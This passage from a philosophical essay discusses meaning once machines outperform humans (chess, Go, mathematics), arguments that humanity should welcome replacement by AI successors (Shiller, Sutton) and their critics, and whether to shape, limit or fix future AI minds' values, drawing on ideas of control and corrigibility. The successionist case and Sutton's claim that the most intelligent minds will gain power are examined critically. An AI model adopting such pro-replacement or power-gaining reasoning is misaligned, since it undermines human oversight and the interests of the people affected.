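One reader told Lederman that only academics think most people could find such projects fulfilling enough, and that most people need objectives that go beyond games. Lederman replied that academics may be unusually bad at living this way, because they love their jobs. He says rock climbing is part of who he is, though he isn't particularly good at it. Another reader, four years into retirement, said that he watches films, plays video games, doesn't look for meaning in his life and is happy. His example suggests that someone can be happy in retirement without looking for meaning, but it doesn't show that games provide meaning.

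Alexander raises a different doubt, about whether sport would survive complete knowledge. If a computer could calculate from a weightlifter's genes and training exactly how much she would lift next year, the winner might simply be the one who didn't miss a session for her mother's funeral. The competition would lose its suspense. Yet thousands of people run marathons knowing they have no chance of winning, and they would still have to run the forty-two kilometres if someone told them their finishing times in advance.

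Climbers who want real danger are harder to satisfy when a machine can always rescue them. Bostrom briefly suggests zones without such machines. Alexander asks what should happen if someone falls into a crevasse there and shouts that she has changed her mind.

Understanding a proof casts doubt on both premises. Euclid proved more than two thousand years ago that there are infinitely many primes, so a teenager who works through the proof today adds nothing to mathematics. Still, it is good for her to see why it must be true, and nobody else can see it for her. Lederman thinks that some understanding is good in itself, even if someone else reached it first. Brain editing might give her the same understanding without the work. She would then have to decide whether she had wanted to understand the proof or to work it out, and many people want both.

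### Chess and Go after the machines

Board game players have for some time faced opponents that nobody can beat. IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest Go players, by four games to one in 2016. Lee retired three years later, saying that even if he became number one, there would be an entity that nobody could defeat.

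Few players share Lee's reason for quitting, which depended on being the best. Someone who already loses to half the members of her local club has no reason to quit because a computer could beat them all. Chess has grown, and Chess.com, the largest site for playing online, passed 100 million members in December 2022. Many of those accounts are dormant, and the pandemic and the television series *The Queen's Gambit* probably explain much of the recent growth. Still, the game's popularity refutes the prediction that people will abandon a game once machines play it better.

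Chess players may play differently now that computers beat them. One of Lederman's readers complains that computers have made the world championship less interesting, because so much now depends on technical preparation. The reader adds that players are turning to Fischer Random, which shuffles the starting order of the back-row pieces. Computers aren't the only cause, since Bobby Fischer introduced that game in 1996, the year before Kasparov's defeat.

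Professional Go players made significantly better moves after superhuman programs appeared, and they tried more moves that nobody had played before. Minkyu Shin and colleagues found this in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023) by using such a program to compare more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021 with the moves it would have played. The study didn't measure whether the players found the game as worthwhile as before.

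Board games are also a favourable case, because nobody ever needed a chess player to win. Machines took away human players' supremacy and some of the game's mystery, but the players had nobody depending on them as patients depend on doctors. The history of chess is therefore good evidence about activities that people pursue for their own sake, but very weak evidence about medicine.

### Mathematicians

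Mathematics lies somewhere between chess and medicine. People do it for pleasure and to find out what is true, and others use the results. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, envisions machines proving thousands of theorems at once. Akshay Venkatesh, also a Fields medallist, has written that mechanising our thinking will change our understanding of what mathematics is. Lederman takes him to suggest that mathematics might become more about human understanding than about getting answers.

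Some mathematicians already care about more than answers. One who commented on Lederman's essay says that when a piece of mathematics inspires him, a main reason is that a human mind discovered it. He says many of his colleagues would agree. A machine's proof could be just as elegant but would lack this source of inspiration. Another reader recalls that in school competitions he knew the problems had solutions and other people were much better than he was, but this didn't lessen his enjoyment. He imagines Amish-like communities of mathematicians who disregard the proofs available outside.

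Lederman doubts that many researchers have these values today. He says he learned to produce knowledge, not merely to acquire it. A new generation might be satisfied with solving competition problems, but that wouldn't console someone who has spent ten years on a conjecture and then learns that a machine has proved it.

Some losses of this kind aren't worth regretting. In 1873, William Shanks published π to 707 decimal places, calculated by hand, but about the last 180 were wrong. He later spent years on a table of the reciprocals of prime numbers that by the 1940s a machine could have produced in a day. Almost all of the table's value lay in having it, rather than in the work of making it. Lederman feels sad about Shanks but doesn't grieve for calculation by hand.

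One reader asks what would happen if an AI knew the answer to a mathematical question but refused to reveal it until a human worked it out. Lederman thinks this would be much like doing a hard sudoku, and quite unlike research. The mathematician would still be the first human to know the answer, but she would be solving a puzzle that the AI had deliberately left for humans to solve.

Machines can also replace people as collaborators before they outperform them. Leiter Reports' *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm* (2026) complains about philosophers in leading departments who could talk to two dozen colleagues but prefer to work out their ideas only with a chatbot. Their colleagues may still have plenty to contribute, but these philosophers no longer ask them.

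### Feeling purposeful and having a purpose

Suqing Wu and colleagues ran four online experiments with 3,562 participants for *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation* (2025). Participants did a short task, such as drafting an email or coming up with ideas, with or without generative AI, and then did a different task alone. Those who had used AI produced better work on the first task, but the improvement didn't carry over to the second. They also reported less intrinsic motivation and more boredom once they were working alone.

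This is some evidence that help from a machine can make unaided work feel duller afterwards. But the tasks were brief, and the participants hadn't devoted their lives to them. A woman who has written poems for thirty years may react quite differently from someone who drafted an email for an experiment.

Longer and better studies could tell us much more about how people feel, including whether most people without needed work become listless, as some of Lederman's readers predict, or only a few do. They couldn't show by themselves whether those people's lives had meaning. Readers of Astral Codex Ten argued about an extreme version of this gap between feeling and meaning. One proposed engineering future minds to find everything they do purposeful. Another objected that this would remove the feeling of purposelessness without giving anyone anything purposeful to do.

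How much a feeling of purpose matters depends on the theory of meaning. Suppose the newcomers return to the valley after ten years and the doctor tells them that her life is full of purpose. On Richard Taylor's subjective account, they have learned most of what they need to know, if she is sincere. On Metz's account, they would have to ask what she had been doing. Susan Wolf would want to know both how the doctor felt and what she had been doing. Wolf would probably count it in the doctor's favour that she was teaching her neighbour's daughter to use a stethoscope because the girl had asked her to.

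## Whether humanity should give way to better minds

So far the newcomers have shared the valley with its people. Some philosophers and AI researchers think it might be better if minds like these eventually had the valley, and everywhere else, to themselves. Replacement, in this sense, means that other minds succeed humanity and take over its place and resources. The case for it looks like this:

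1. What ultimately matters is how much impersonal value the world contains, whoever's lives contain it.
2. With the same resources, stronger minds would realise more of it than humans would.
3. We should allow or welcome whatever brings about more of what ultimately matters.
4. So we should allow or welcome stronger minds' taking our place.

*AI Successors Worth Creating?* names the roboticist Hans Moravec (1988) and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky (1994) among earlier writers who suggested that it could be desirable for artificial successors to replace humanity.

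### Shiller on stepping aside

Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* starts from two assumptions. The first is that people will be able to build minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, so that artificial creatures could fall in love, write novels and enjoy a beautiful theorem. The second is that it will be fairly easy to leave out the faults evolution gave us, such as ageing, cruelty and wanting things we can't have.

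He adds what he calls the Future Beneficence Principle: if a fairly small sacrifice on our part would make the lives of future generations much better, we should make it, even if that changes who those generations are. The last clause is essential because artificial successors would exist instead of our great-grandchildren, not as happier versions of them.

Shiller argues for this principle mainly by pointing out that most people already accept its mirror image, which is that we shouldn't gain a little by leaving future generations much worse off, even if our choice changes who they are. Suppose a country burns coal for a century. The policy affects who meets whom and when they have children, so eventually nobody alive would have existed under a cleaner policy. None of them can say the coal made them worse off than they would otherwise have been, but most of us still think burning it was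 wrong.

One might accept this and still deny that we have to make the future *better*. Shiller thinks it is hard to explain the difference. If every policy produces different people, nobody's well-being goes up or down, and we are only choosing between a happier population and a less happy one. He also points out that most long-term policies do both good and harm, so we could hardly do anything if only the harm counted.

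Shiller argues that human beings need food, land and a great deal of room, and that the same resources could support artificial lives that go much better. Once such lives are possible, he says, we should "engineer the extinction of the human race". He rules out force and suicide. Each human generation could be smaller than the one before, and the last humans would have their artificial progeny for company. He calls replacing ourselves "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species", but he doesn't claim that it is a duty, and he thinks people may have a right to human children.

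Even this modest conclusion depends on treating the artificial minds as *our* next generation. Suppose the people of a neighbouring valley are by temperament much happier than the doctor's neighbours, and would be even in the same houses. Future Beneficence seems to imply that it would be good and decent of the doctor's neighbours to have no more children and leave their houses to the other valley's children. Few people would think less of them for declining. Shiller could say that the case seems odd only because of our attachments, but then the principle requires much more than the coal example suggested.

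Someone who accepts the strict version of Korsgaard's tethered value can reject the argument at an earlier step. On that view, neither of two scenarios is better if they contain entirely different creatures, so a world of happy machines isn't better than a world of less happy humans. But the view has a serious problem, because anyone who holds it can't say that the coal made the future worse either.

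Shiller considers three objections himself:

- Imperfection makes lives deeper. He replies that designers could give artificial creatures whatever limitations are good for them, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans already had the right amount of misery.
- We could improve human beings instead. He thinks it is probably easier to start afresh than to repair a body that nobody designed for repair, and even perfect humans would need a lot of food.
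- Humans add to the world's diversity, as gorillas and blue whales do. He replies that artificial creatures could be more varied than we are, and that a few small human communities would be enough to keep the species going.

If small communities may stay, as the last reply concedes, then the argument supports having fewer humans rather than none. Whether there should be a few thousand or a few billion depends on how much the successors would lose by sharing, which might be very little in a large universe.

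### Sutton on what is coming anyway

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, helped found reinforcement learning, in which machines learn by trial, error and reward. He thinks succession is inevitable, either to AI or to AI-augmented humans. Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, records the four steps of his argument. First, no organisation runs the world, and people don't agree on how to run it. Second, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works. Third, they won't stop at the human level. Fourth, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power over time.

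The last step is the least certain, because the cleverest people are seldom the most powerful. It is more plausible when the gap in intelligence is as wide as the one between humans and chimpanzees. But even if all four steps are true, they don't establish whether we should be glad, since people can have good reason to delay something inevitable, as they do with death.

Sutton has another reason for being glad. From "the point of view of the universe", he says, we are at one of its great transitions. Dust formed stars, stars made planets, and planets gave rise to life. Living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas designed minds could understand and redesign themselves. He thinks we should be proud of starting this transition.

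Sidgwick also used the phrase "the point of view of the universe", but to say that one individual's good matters no more than another's. Sutton uses it to describe how large a change is, and a large change may be bad. The asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs was also a turning point. Bernard Williams would deny that the universe has a point of view.

Sutton also says that how people feel about change depends on what they think of the present, which he thinks is pretty bad. Patel, who accepts the four steps, replies that he would want to know what kind of change he was agreeing to. Someone in Russia in the 1900s could have thought the tsar was governing badly and still have asked about the Bolsheviks before supporting them. Sutton answers that we should try to make the future good, but shouldn't feel entitled to have it go our way because we were here first. That is a reason for modesty,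 but it doesn't help us tell a better successor from a worse one.

### What successors would have to be like

Shiller stipulates that humanity's successors are conscious, kind and happy, which makes it true by assumption that stronger minds would realise more value. This premise has almost no support in Sutton's argument. His successors take over because they are good at gaining resources, and a process that rewards that ability need not produce anything else of value.

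Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal. If so, a mind that wanted only to count sand could outcompete us for the planet and then cover it with counting machines. There may also be nobody who enjoys the counting. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines a society full of economic and technological marvels in which nobody is conscious, and calls it "a Disneyland without children". If only conscious states are good, that society would be worth no more than an empty planet.

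The thesis doesn't show that valuable successors are unlikely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the forum LessWrong, makes the stronger claim in his post *Value is Fragile* (2009) that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it inherits human values in detail. He imagines a mind that has almost all our values but doesn't get bored, so it finds one excellent experience and repeats it forever. Another mind enjoys every feeling that humans enjoy but doesn't care whether the feelings are about anything real, so it keeps feeling that it has made a great discovery without having made one.

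Value is more fragile if its parts multiply than if they add. Suppose a life scores 10 for pleasure and 10 for variety, and a mind indifferent to variety eliminates it to raise pleasure to 20. The life is still worth 20 if the scores add, but its value falls from 100 to zero if they multiply. Yudkowsky's examples are persuasive because pleasure and variety each seem to be worth little without the other. Relief from pain seems different, since it is good for a creature to stop hurting even if its life contains little else.

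Another reply compares future minds with other animals. An elephant who leads her herd to water has no interest in novels or theorems, yet most people think her life is worth having. If they are right, minds with their own loves and curiosities might have valuable lives without sharing human aims. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a life must resemble a human life to be worth anything, but it gives us little reason to think machines' lives would be valuable. Elephants inherited fear, attachment and play from ancestors they share with us. Even octopuses, whose ancestors split from ours more than five hundred million years ago, evolved to look for food and avoid injury. A designed mind need not have any of these feelings or drives.

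A successor civilisation of many minds with different aims would be less risky than a single mind that controlled everything. If one of them never got bored, it could repeat its favourite experience forever while the others did something else.

The phrase "almost nothing of worth" also raises the question of who is judging. If value is subjective, Yudkowsky's claim is true when humans make it, and the mind without boredom might truthfully call its own future wonderful. This doesn't help an advocate of replacement, who wants to persuade humans. A realist can say that human standards might be wrong, but would need a reason to expect the successors' standards to be better.

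Shiller could accept everything Yudkowsky says and tell the designers to copy human values carefully. The designers would have to know in advance which human traits matter, and if they forgot something like boredom, there might be no humans left to notice the omission. Shiller grants that sceptics may reasonably doubt whether anyone could ever know that an artificial mind is conscious, but he thinks this doesn't change the moral question, because the doubt might one day disappear.

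### Dying out and no longer existing

People who are horrified by human extinction may be thinking of two different things. One is the process of dying out, which could involve billions of violent deaths. The other is the state of affairs afterwards, in which there are no humans. Philosophers who write about extinction disagree about whether that state is bad in itself:

- On an equivalence view, how bad extinction is depends entirely on how it comes about.
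- On a further-loss view, the absence of humans afterwards is an additional loss.
- On a pro-extinctionist view, it is better if there are no humans, though getting there might still be terrible.

Derek Parfit's best-known example shows how the first two differ. He compared a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity with one that kills everybody. On an equivalence view, the second war is worse only because more people die. Parfit thought it was much worse, because it would also prevent everything humanity might have done in the following millions of years.

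Extinction in the strict sense means that humanity disappears forever and leaves no successors. Replacement is therefore a separate case.

| What happens | Equivalence view | Further-loss view | Pro-extinctionist view |
|---|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe kills everyone, and no successors exist | Bad, because of the suffering and deaths | Worse than that, because the future is lost too | The catastrophe is bad, but what follows it is better |
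| People choose to have fewer children until nobody is left, and no successors exist | Not bad, if nobody suffers | Bad | Good |
| The same, but artificial minds flourish afterwards | Not bad, if nobody suffers | It depends on whether successors can supply what is lost | Good only if the objection was to humans and not to conscious life in general |

Shiller's plan corresponds to the bottom row. Whether artificial successors could make up for our disappearance depends on what would be lost. They could supply future happiness or scientific discovery, perhaps in larger quantities, but they couldn't replace humanity itself.

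An equivalence view removes one objection to a painless replacement but gives no reason in favour of it. Shiller says that philosophers have argued convincingly that an early end to humanity isn't inherently bad. But if a future without humans isn't bad, why would a future without happy machines be bad? He can answer that we needn't create anybody, but that if there are going to be successors, we should prefer well-off ones to badly-off ones. But then dying out without successors would be just as decent as replacing ourselves.

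### Williams's aliens

At the end of *The Human Prejudice*, Williams imagines aliens who are kind, reasonable, moderately good-looking, and much better than us at running peaceful societies. They have learned that too much cultural independence leads to instability, so they propose to painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some other peculiarities.

Williams expects humans to divide into collaborators and resisters. Some collaborators might just think resistance is hopeless, but he is interested in those who would join the aliens on principle, because they believe the moral arguments the aliens accept are good arguments for anyone. The resisters organise under slogans like "Defend humanity". Williams thinks they are appealing to loyalty to one's species, an ethical idea we already use whenever we help someone just because she is human. We never have to spell it out, because no other creature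 on Earth could appeal to the same idea on behalf of *its* species.

Williams then supposes that the aliens study our history and conclude, without any malice, that our prejudices are incurable and that this part of the universe will never improve until we are gone. A collaborator may feel reluctant to go along with them. But she has already agreed to distrust feelings that only humans share, so she can't be sure that her reluctance isn't another self-serving prejudice. Williams thinks the only question left is "Which side are you on?"

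Grau quotes Peter Singer's answer, "I'm on the side that does what is right". Singer finds it far-fetched that a fair-minded and well-informed judge could ever decide that there was no alternative to removing us. But if there really were no alternative, he thinks we should overcome our tribal instincts and accept it. Julian Savulescu says self-interest could give people good reason to resist even if morality didn't. Grau objects that this changes the subject, because Williams was asking whether someone who rejects loyalty to the species could resist on *moral* grounds.

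At least one moral ground is available to both of them. If the aliens intend to kill us, people can resist because killing people is wrong, just as they could if the aliens were human, without appealing to loyalty to their species. To test that loyalty, the aliens would have to ask us politely to have no more children, as Shiller suggests. Many people would still want to refuse, and not all of them could cite their own interests, since some wouldn't want children anyway.

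The obvious worry about species loyalty is that racists also appeal to loyalty to their own kind. Racists have needed false claims to defend theirs, and Williams points to another difference. Animals can't argue back, so when humans decide what to do about them, the only possible question is how we should treat them. A white man who thinks the only question about black people is how "we" should treat "them" is already prejudiced, because black people can speak for themselves.

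This is a good defence of favouring humans over pigs, but a much weaker one of favouring humans over aliens, because aliens could argue back too. Williams himself says that anyone who thought the only question was how we should treat such visitors would have badly underestimated the problem.

He also admits that group loyalties often bring lies, coercion and violence. He claims that the idea of loyalty to humanity makes sense, that such loyalty can give life a richness that pure benevolence lacks, and that its merits are open to ethical argument. He observes that many critical people dislike such loyalty in dominant groups but have some sympathy for it in subordinate ones. Humans would be the subordinate group beside much stronger minds. What someone wants to do out of loyalty also matters. For example, a Basque speaker can want her language to survive without wanting to keep Spanish speakers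 out of her hospital.

Loyalty to humanity also requires some idea of who is human. Savulescu asks us to imagine learning that half the people we know are made of silicon. Most of us wouldn't much mind, and he takes this to show that species doesn't really matter to us. Grau replies that it shows only that the *biologist's* notion of a species doesn't matter. He argues that the ordinary notion of a human being, which grew out of how people live together, would expand to include our silicon neighbours.

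Our sense of kinship might one day stretch to include machines that grew up among us. Sutton says we can choose to regard AIs as our offspring and celebrate their achievements, or to say that they are not us and be horrified, though he finds it strange that such a strong feeling could be a matter of choice. Patel points out that kinship alone doesn't settle who should inherit the future, since the Nazis were human and nobody would be happy to hand it to them for that reason.

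### Keeping what already exists

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen offers a reason to refuse replacement that doesn't depend on being human. *Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen, 2011) defends a bias in favour of keeping valuable things, even when something more valuable could replace them. A person can value a thing not only for the amount of value it contains, but also as the particular thing it is or for its special relation to her. Cohen adds, more briefly, that we have to accept some things as given.

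Suppose a museum curator would happily smash a fine statue to make room for a slightly finer one. Cohen thinks she cares about the value in the statue but not about the statue itself. In a passage quoted in *Question of Conservatism* (2008), he admits that conservatives like him "sacrifice value in order not to sacrifice things that have value".

Cohen can therefore grant that the successors' world would contain more impersonal value than ours. He rejects the premise that we should welcome whatever brings about more of it. *Alignment and Succession* gives an example that fits his view well: a designed forest with handholds on the trees, glowing mushrooms to light the paths, no ticks, and bears that never attack anyone. Its author thinks this forest would be wonderful but wouldn't want it to replace all the natural ones.

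Cohen thought the bias had limits but wouldn't say how strong it should be. *The Truth in Conservatism* (Harry, 2007) quotes him asking readers not to expect him to weigh this truth against others that may conflict with it. He therefore leaves open whether the bias should prevail if the successors' lives would be a thousand times better than ours.

*Question of Conservatism* attributes the bias to love. It argues that we wouldn't trade our friends for better relationships with strangers because attachment distorts our preferences in fortunate ways, and that Cohen was wrong to turn this distortion into a principle. *Against Conservatism About Value* adds that people tend to prefer whatever they already have, so we would share Cohen's intuition even if it were false.

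It also discusses *when* the loss of a valuable thing is bad. Suppose humans are worth 100 units a year and their successors would be worth 110. If replacing us is bad only at the moment it happens, and counts as a loss of 500 units, the successors make up for it in fifty years. Cohen's bias would then only delay the case for replacement. If the loss instead continues at 20 units a year for as long as humans would have lasted, the successors fall a further 10 units behind every year. But then the extinction of the dinosaurs may still count as a loss every year, however much good has come from mammals since. Both results are uncomfortable, though a conservative could say that the reason not to destroy something isn't a loss to be weighed against gains at all.

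In *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, Sass (2021) argues that people who want to maximise value can explain many of Cohen's cases if they count a thing's history as part of its value. A medieval cathedral may be worth more than a prettier modern copy because of what happened in it. Humanity also has a long history, which no successor could acquire by being more intelligent, though a sufficiently good future might still outweigh the value of that history.

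Another complication is that individual humans die, so humanity continues only if people keep creating new humans. In the University of Oxford lecture *Conservatism, Temporal Bias, and Future Generations* (2015), Samuel Scheffler argues that our reasons for caring about future generations depend partly on a conservative disposition to sustain what we already value. On this view, someone who loves string quartets has a reason to hope that people will play them after her death. She might be almost as happy if machines played them with real feeling, but not happy at all if her successors were blissful but unable to hear music.

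Cohen's conservatism protects whoever already exists. Once valuable artificial minds existed, it would give us the same sort of reason not to replace them, even with happier humans. Williams's appeal to loyalty, by contrast, would still favor humans.

### The quarrel over successionism

Critics call the view that humanity should welcome its replacement "successionism". Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) argues that we need a new humanism before the successionists win. It quotes Brad Carson, a former US congressman, who wants AI to be a tool that helps humans flourish.

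In *The future of AI*, a talk for mathematicians and scientists in Los Angeles, Sutton (2026) said that we can see AI as the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe and that, if so, we should embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* reports that he expects superintelligent agents to take several decades and to be an "unalloyed good" for the world.

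*Why I Am Not a Successionist* argues against giving way to better minds. Its author prefers his own kind and believes that biology has built this preference into him. He prefers his relatives to strangers with similar traits, and he would never sterilise or kill them so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place. He says he could understand someone who thought humanity was doomed and took comfort in the survival of other minds, but he rejects the demand that we choose our own extinction and be happy about it.

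His feeling about his family doesn't prove that replacement would be wrong, since less admirable preferences also come from biology. But it does show how much the successionist is asking people to give up. Shiller describes the sacrifice for present people as comparatively small because nobody has to die early. If most people care as much about the human future as this author does, giving it up would be a large sacrifice, and Future Beneficence applies only when the sacrifice is small.

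Other critics also oppose succession, but for different reasons. A commenter on *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, a LessWrong post, condensed several of them into slogans. "The AI you want isn't the AI you'll get" is about whether the successors would be any good, and someone who accepted Shiller's conclusion could agree with it. "Nazis thought they were inevitable too" is a reply to arguments like Sutton's. "Let our children decide AI" is only a call for delay. "Humans really do matter" is the only one of these slogans that is an objection to replacement even by successors as good as Shiller assumes.

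The two camps may be closer on gradual change. *Why I Am Not a Successionist* would accept some extremely gradual improvement of human beings. Cohen's principle may not rule this out, since *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (2013) develops his remarks into an argument against enhancement and finds that the argument fails. A child with a better memory is still somebody's child and knows the family jokes. After a thousand such generations, our descendants might be as different from us as Shiller's artificial creatures, though no parent had chosen to replace anyone.

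Sutton also says that he wants change to be voluntary, not imposed. This condition rules out the worst version of Williams's alien scenario, but it is surprising if all that matters is more impersonal value, since a large enough gain would then justify imposing the change. Voluntary replacement is also hard to arrange, because a couple who decide not to have children can't make that decision for other couples.

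## Whether human values, or fear of stronger minds, should bind the minds that come later

The doctor and her neighbours had to accept the newcomers as they were because they hadn't made them. But people do make artificial minds, and whoever makes the first very powerful ones will determine, on purpose or through carelessness, what those minds care about and how much freedom they have. Someone who would never step aside for better minds still has to decide how far she may go to make later minds suit her.

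### Shaping, limiting and fixing

Binding future minds can mean any of these:

- Shaping: the makers give a mind some values rather than others when they make it.
- Limiting: people restrict what a mind may do, whatever it values.
- Fixing: people settle what all later minds will value, in a way that nobody can undo.

Suppose the valley builds a machine to run its clinic. The builders shape it if they make it care about patients. They limit it if they require the doctor's signature before it can prescribe morphine. They fix its values if neither it nor any machine descended from it can ever revise its idea of health. People can do one of these without the others. Parents, for example, shape a child's values but hope she will correct their mistakes.

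*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes several approaches to making AI safe. Value-alignment, a kind of shaping, gives the AI the goal of doing good. Control, a kind of limiting, prevents it from doing harm even if it tries. Corrigibility means that it lets at least some humans correct it. This also takes shaping, because the makers have to build in the willingness to accept correction, but it is nearly the opposite of fixing values in place. How much good corrigibility does depends on who makes the corrections.

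People already alive have a stake in this. Nobody thinks it prejudiced to insist that a neighbour's lorry has brakes, and a mind that could poison the valley's water is more dangerous than a lorry. This is a good argument for limits and also for shaping what minds want, since a mind that doesn't want to poison anyone is safer than one that merely can't. It is a weak argument for fixing what minds will value in a thousand years, when the doctor and her neighbours will be dead.

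Another argument for shaping the values of later minds is that makers can't avoid it. A builder who ignores values still ends up with a mind that values something, perhaps whatever sold best. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that if we don't influence the values of future agents, other people, chance or natural selection will. He sees no reason to favor what nature produces, since it also produced smallpox and parasitic wasps. But makers don't have to make their influence permanent.

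### Lewis and the poultry-keeper

C. S. Lewis, the literary scholar and Christian writer, made the best-known case against this kind of power in *The Abolition of Man* (1943). He imagined a generation, perhaps in the hundredth century, that masters heredity and education so completely that it can decide what all its descendants will value. Lewis wrote that what people would call humanity's conquest of nature would mean "the rule of a few hundreds of men over billions upon billions of men". Later generations might own wonderful machines, but that earlier generation would already have determined how they used them.

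Lewis knew that adults have always shaped children. He thought earlier teachers were different because they answered to the same moral law as their pupils. He called this law the Tao, and believed that cultures all over the world had recognised it. A Roman father who tells his son that it is sweet and seemly to die for one's country is passing on something he believes. If the father doesn't believe it and only thinks that brave sons are useful, he is treating the boy as a poultry-keeper treats young birds. Lewis called the future rulers "conditioners" and supposed that they would no longer believe in the Tao. His charge against them is roughly this:

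1. Whoever decides what later people will value rules over them.
2. Such rule is tyranny unless rulers and ruled both answer to a moral law that neither of them made.
3. The conditioners answer to no such law, and have only their own impulses to go on.
4. So the conditioners are tyrants, even if they mean well.

Carlsmith takes this seriously because he thinks people who set the values of powerful AI could end up in much the same position as Lewis's conditioners. Assuming there is an objective moral law, he agrees with much of what Lewis says. Conditioners who had lost sight of that law might do terrible things. Even if they happened to do the right things, they would be imposing their own will rather than helping others see the truth.

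Lewis says almost nothing about what we should do if there is no such law. As Carlsmith says, warning that something dreadful follows unless morality is objective gives no evidence that it is. Lewis's argument also applies far too widely, since without the Tao every parent and teacher would be a poultry-keeper in his sense. Parents couldn't escape the charge by teaching a child only what she would endorse, because a three-year-old has no settled outlook, so there may be no fact about whether, deep down, she would despise sharing.

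The problem is Lewis's second premise. A woman who raises her daughter to be kind, because she loves kindness and hopes the girl will too, isn't a tyrant, even if value comes from human attitudes.

### Creating Bob and altering Alice

Carlsmith adds the example of a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Alice, who wants there to be as many paperclips as possible. You can divert the boulder towards another button, which will create Bob, who loves joy and beauty and is very glad to exist. If you choose Bob, you have decided what somebody will value, but you haven't broken into Alice's house while she slept and rewired her brain.

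Foreseeing what Bob would choose doesn't make him less free, either. Suppose you learned that a powerful being had created you because it expected you to want your present career. You could still resign. Everyone's values have causes, and Carlsmith argues that a deliberate cause takes away no more freedom than an unintended one.

This seems correct about freedom, but the fact that Bob is glad to exist doesn't show that it was right to make him. A dictator might fill the future with happy copies of himself, all loyal to his regime, and each would be glad to exist. Carlsmith gives this example himself and accepts that people can shape future minds tyrannically even if they never alter anyone.

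Today's engineers train an AI system by adjusting its internal connections again and again, so they aren't choosing between two buttons either. If a mind with its own aims appears halfway through, the remaining adjustments alter a mind that already exists. Carlsmith thinks this could be wrong in the way brainwashing is, if such systems matter morally. Whether it is acceptable to influence a person depends partly on whether they consent, understand what is happening and can leave, and on how the influence works. He is happy for others to try to change his values with thought experiments, but not by adjusting his neurons.

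Carlsmith allows exceptions. Suppose a Nazi is about to kill five children, and the only way to stop him is a dart containing a drug that will make him permanently kind. Carlsmith thinks you may fire it at him, but not at a law-abiding woman who stacks boxes of paperclips in her back yard, though her values may be stranger than the Nazi's. So altering an existing mind is easiest to justify when it restrains what that mind does and protects other people, and much harder when the aim is to make the mind more like us.

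### When nobody can change the values again

Lewis's charge is most convincing when he directs it at fixing values permanently. The effects of an ordinary upbringing fade over generations. If each generation passed on half of what was distinctive about its values, only about a thousandth would remain after ten generations, whereas perfect copying would preserve all of it even after ten thousand.

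Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes how people might come to transmit their values exactly from one generation to the next. They might also learn to modify themselves, so that a religious zealot could give himself unshakeable certainty. Writers on the subject call the result value lock-in. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill estimates that the variance in the future's value, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ, will fall by about a third this century. He expects most of that fall to come from causes other than human extinction or AI taking control.

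The economist Robin Hanson is more doubtful. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he says that even a power that dominated the Earth for a very long time would face competition from alien civilisations in roughly a billion years, so its values wouldn't last forever. That is true if such aliens exist, but people would still have to live under the regime until then. Hanson also objects that MacAskill's remedy requires a central power strong enough to stop change for a while and limit competition between values. The people who held that power might well prefer to keep it.

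The case against fixing human values holds even if our present values are not especially bad. Lewis was grateful that educational theorists like Plato never had the power to condition everybody who came after them. The Athenians of Plato's time were no less confident in their values than we are in ours, and if they had fixed them for everyone, we would presumably still keep slaves and see nothing wrong with it.

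There is still a case for a few permanent rules, such as a ban on torture. If later minds agree with us about torture, the ban hardly restricts them, and if they no longer agree, it protects their victims. But the people drafting it now must word it for beings nobody has met. For example, a permanent ban on causing pain would have looked humane before anaesthetics, but it would have outlawed surgery.

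### Humans who serve ants

Limits may also have drawbacks that the people who impose them can't see. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines that ants have somehow got humans to do what the ants want, as ants understand it. He writes seven short fictional memoirs by such humans, each living under a different arrangement.

| What the humans do or may do | What happens |
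|---|---|
| Help with the ants' ordinary tasks, such as building bridges and spearing anteaters | They never study disease, and colonies collapse without anyone knowing why. |
| Act freely, but with a built-in satisfaction in killing anteaters | They farm anteaters and release them beside the colonies in order to spear them. |
| Study in their spare time, but act only as before | They identify a deadly fungus and do nothing about it. |
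| Study freely, but only give the ants information | They can tell the ants where to find food, but can't explain infection. |
| Act on what they know, but only in ways the ants would recognise | They lead infected ants away, but can't use an antifungal drug, and many colonies collapse. |
| Do anything except alter the ant hill and other things the ants hold sacred | They fill other planets with laboratories for protecting the ants, who can never leave Earth. |
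| Whatever the ants would want if they understood what humans understand | A council argues about what that is, and engineers build a spaceship for ants. |

The anteater farms come from shaping that went wrong. The ants meant to make humans hate anteaters but instead made humans enjoy killing them. In the next three rows, limits prevent the humans from helping. The sacred ant hill is an example of fixing. Conitzer suggests that the ants might have liked to settle other planets, even in slightly different hills, but nobody can offer them the chance.

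The story is a weaker argument against limits than it looks. An ant can't tell an antifungal drug from an anteater farm, because it understands neither. If the ants lifted the limit so that humans could use the drug, they would also allow the farms. Because the ants understand so much less than humans do, limits can deprive them of great benefits, but having no limits is just as dangerous for them.

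The gap between us and later minds may also be much smaller than the gap between ants and us. Ants have never understood a human explanation, but a patient who knows no chemistry can still follow why she should finish her antibiotics. Conitzer suspects that many AI safety researchers have a more modest machine in mind, perhaps one that is far better than us at a few things. He doesn't claim that alignment is hopeless or that we should set superintelligence free.

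### What we would want if we knew more

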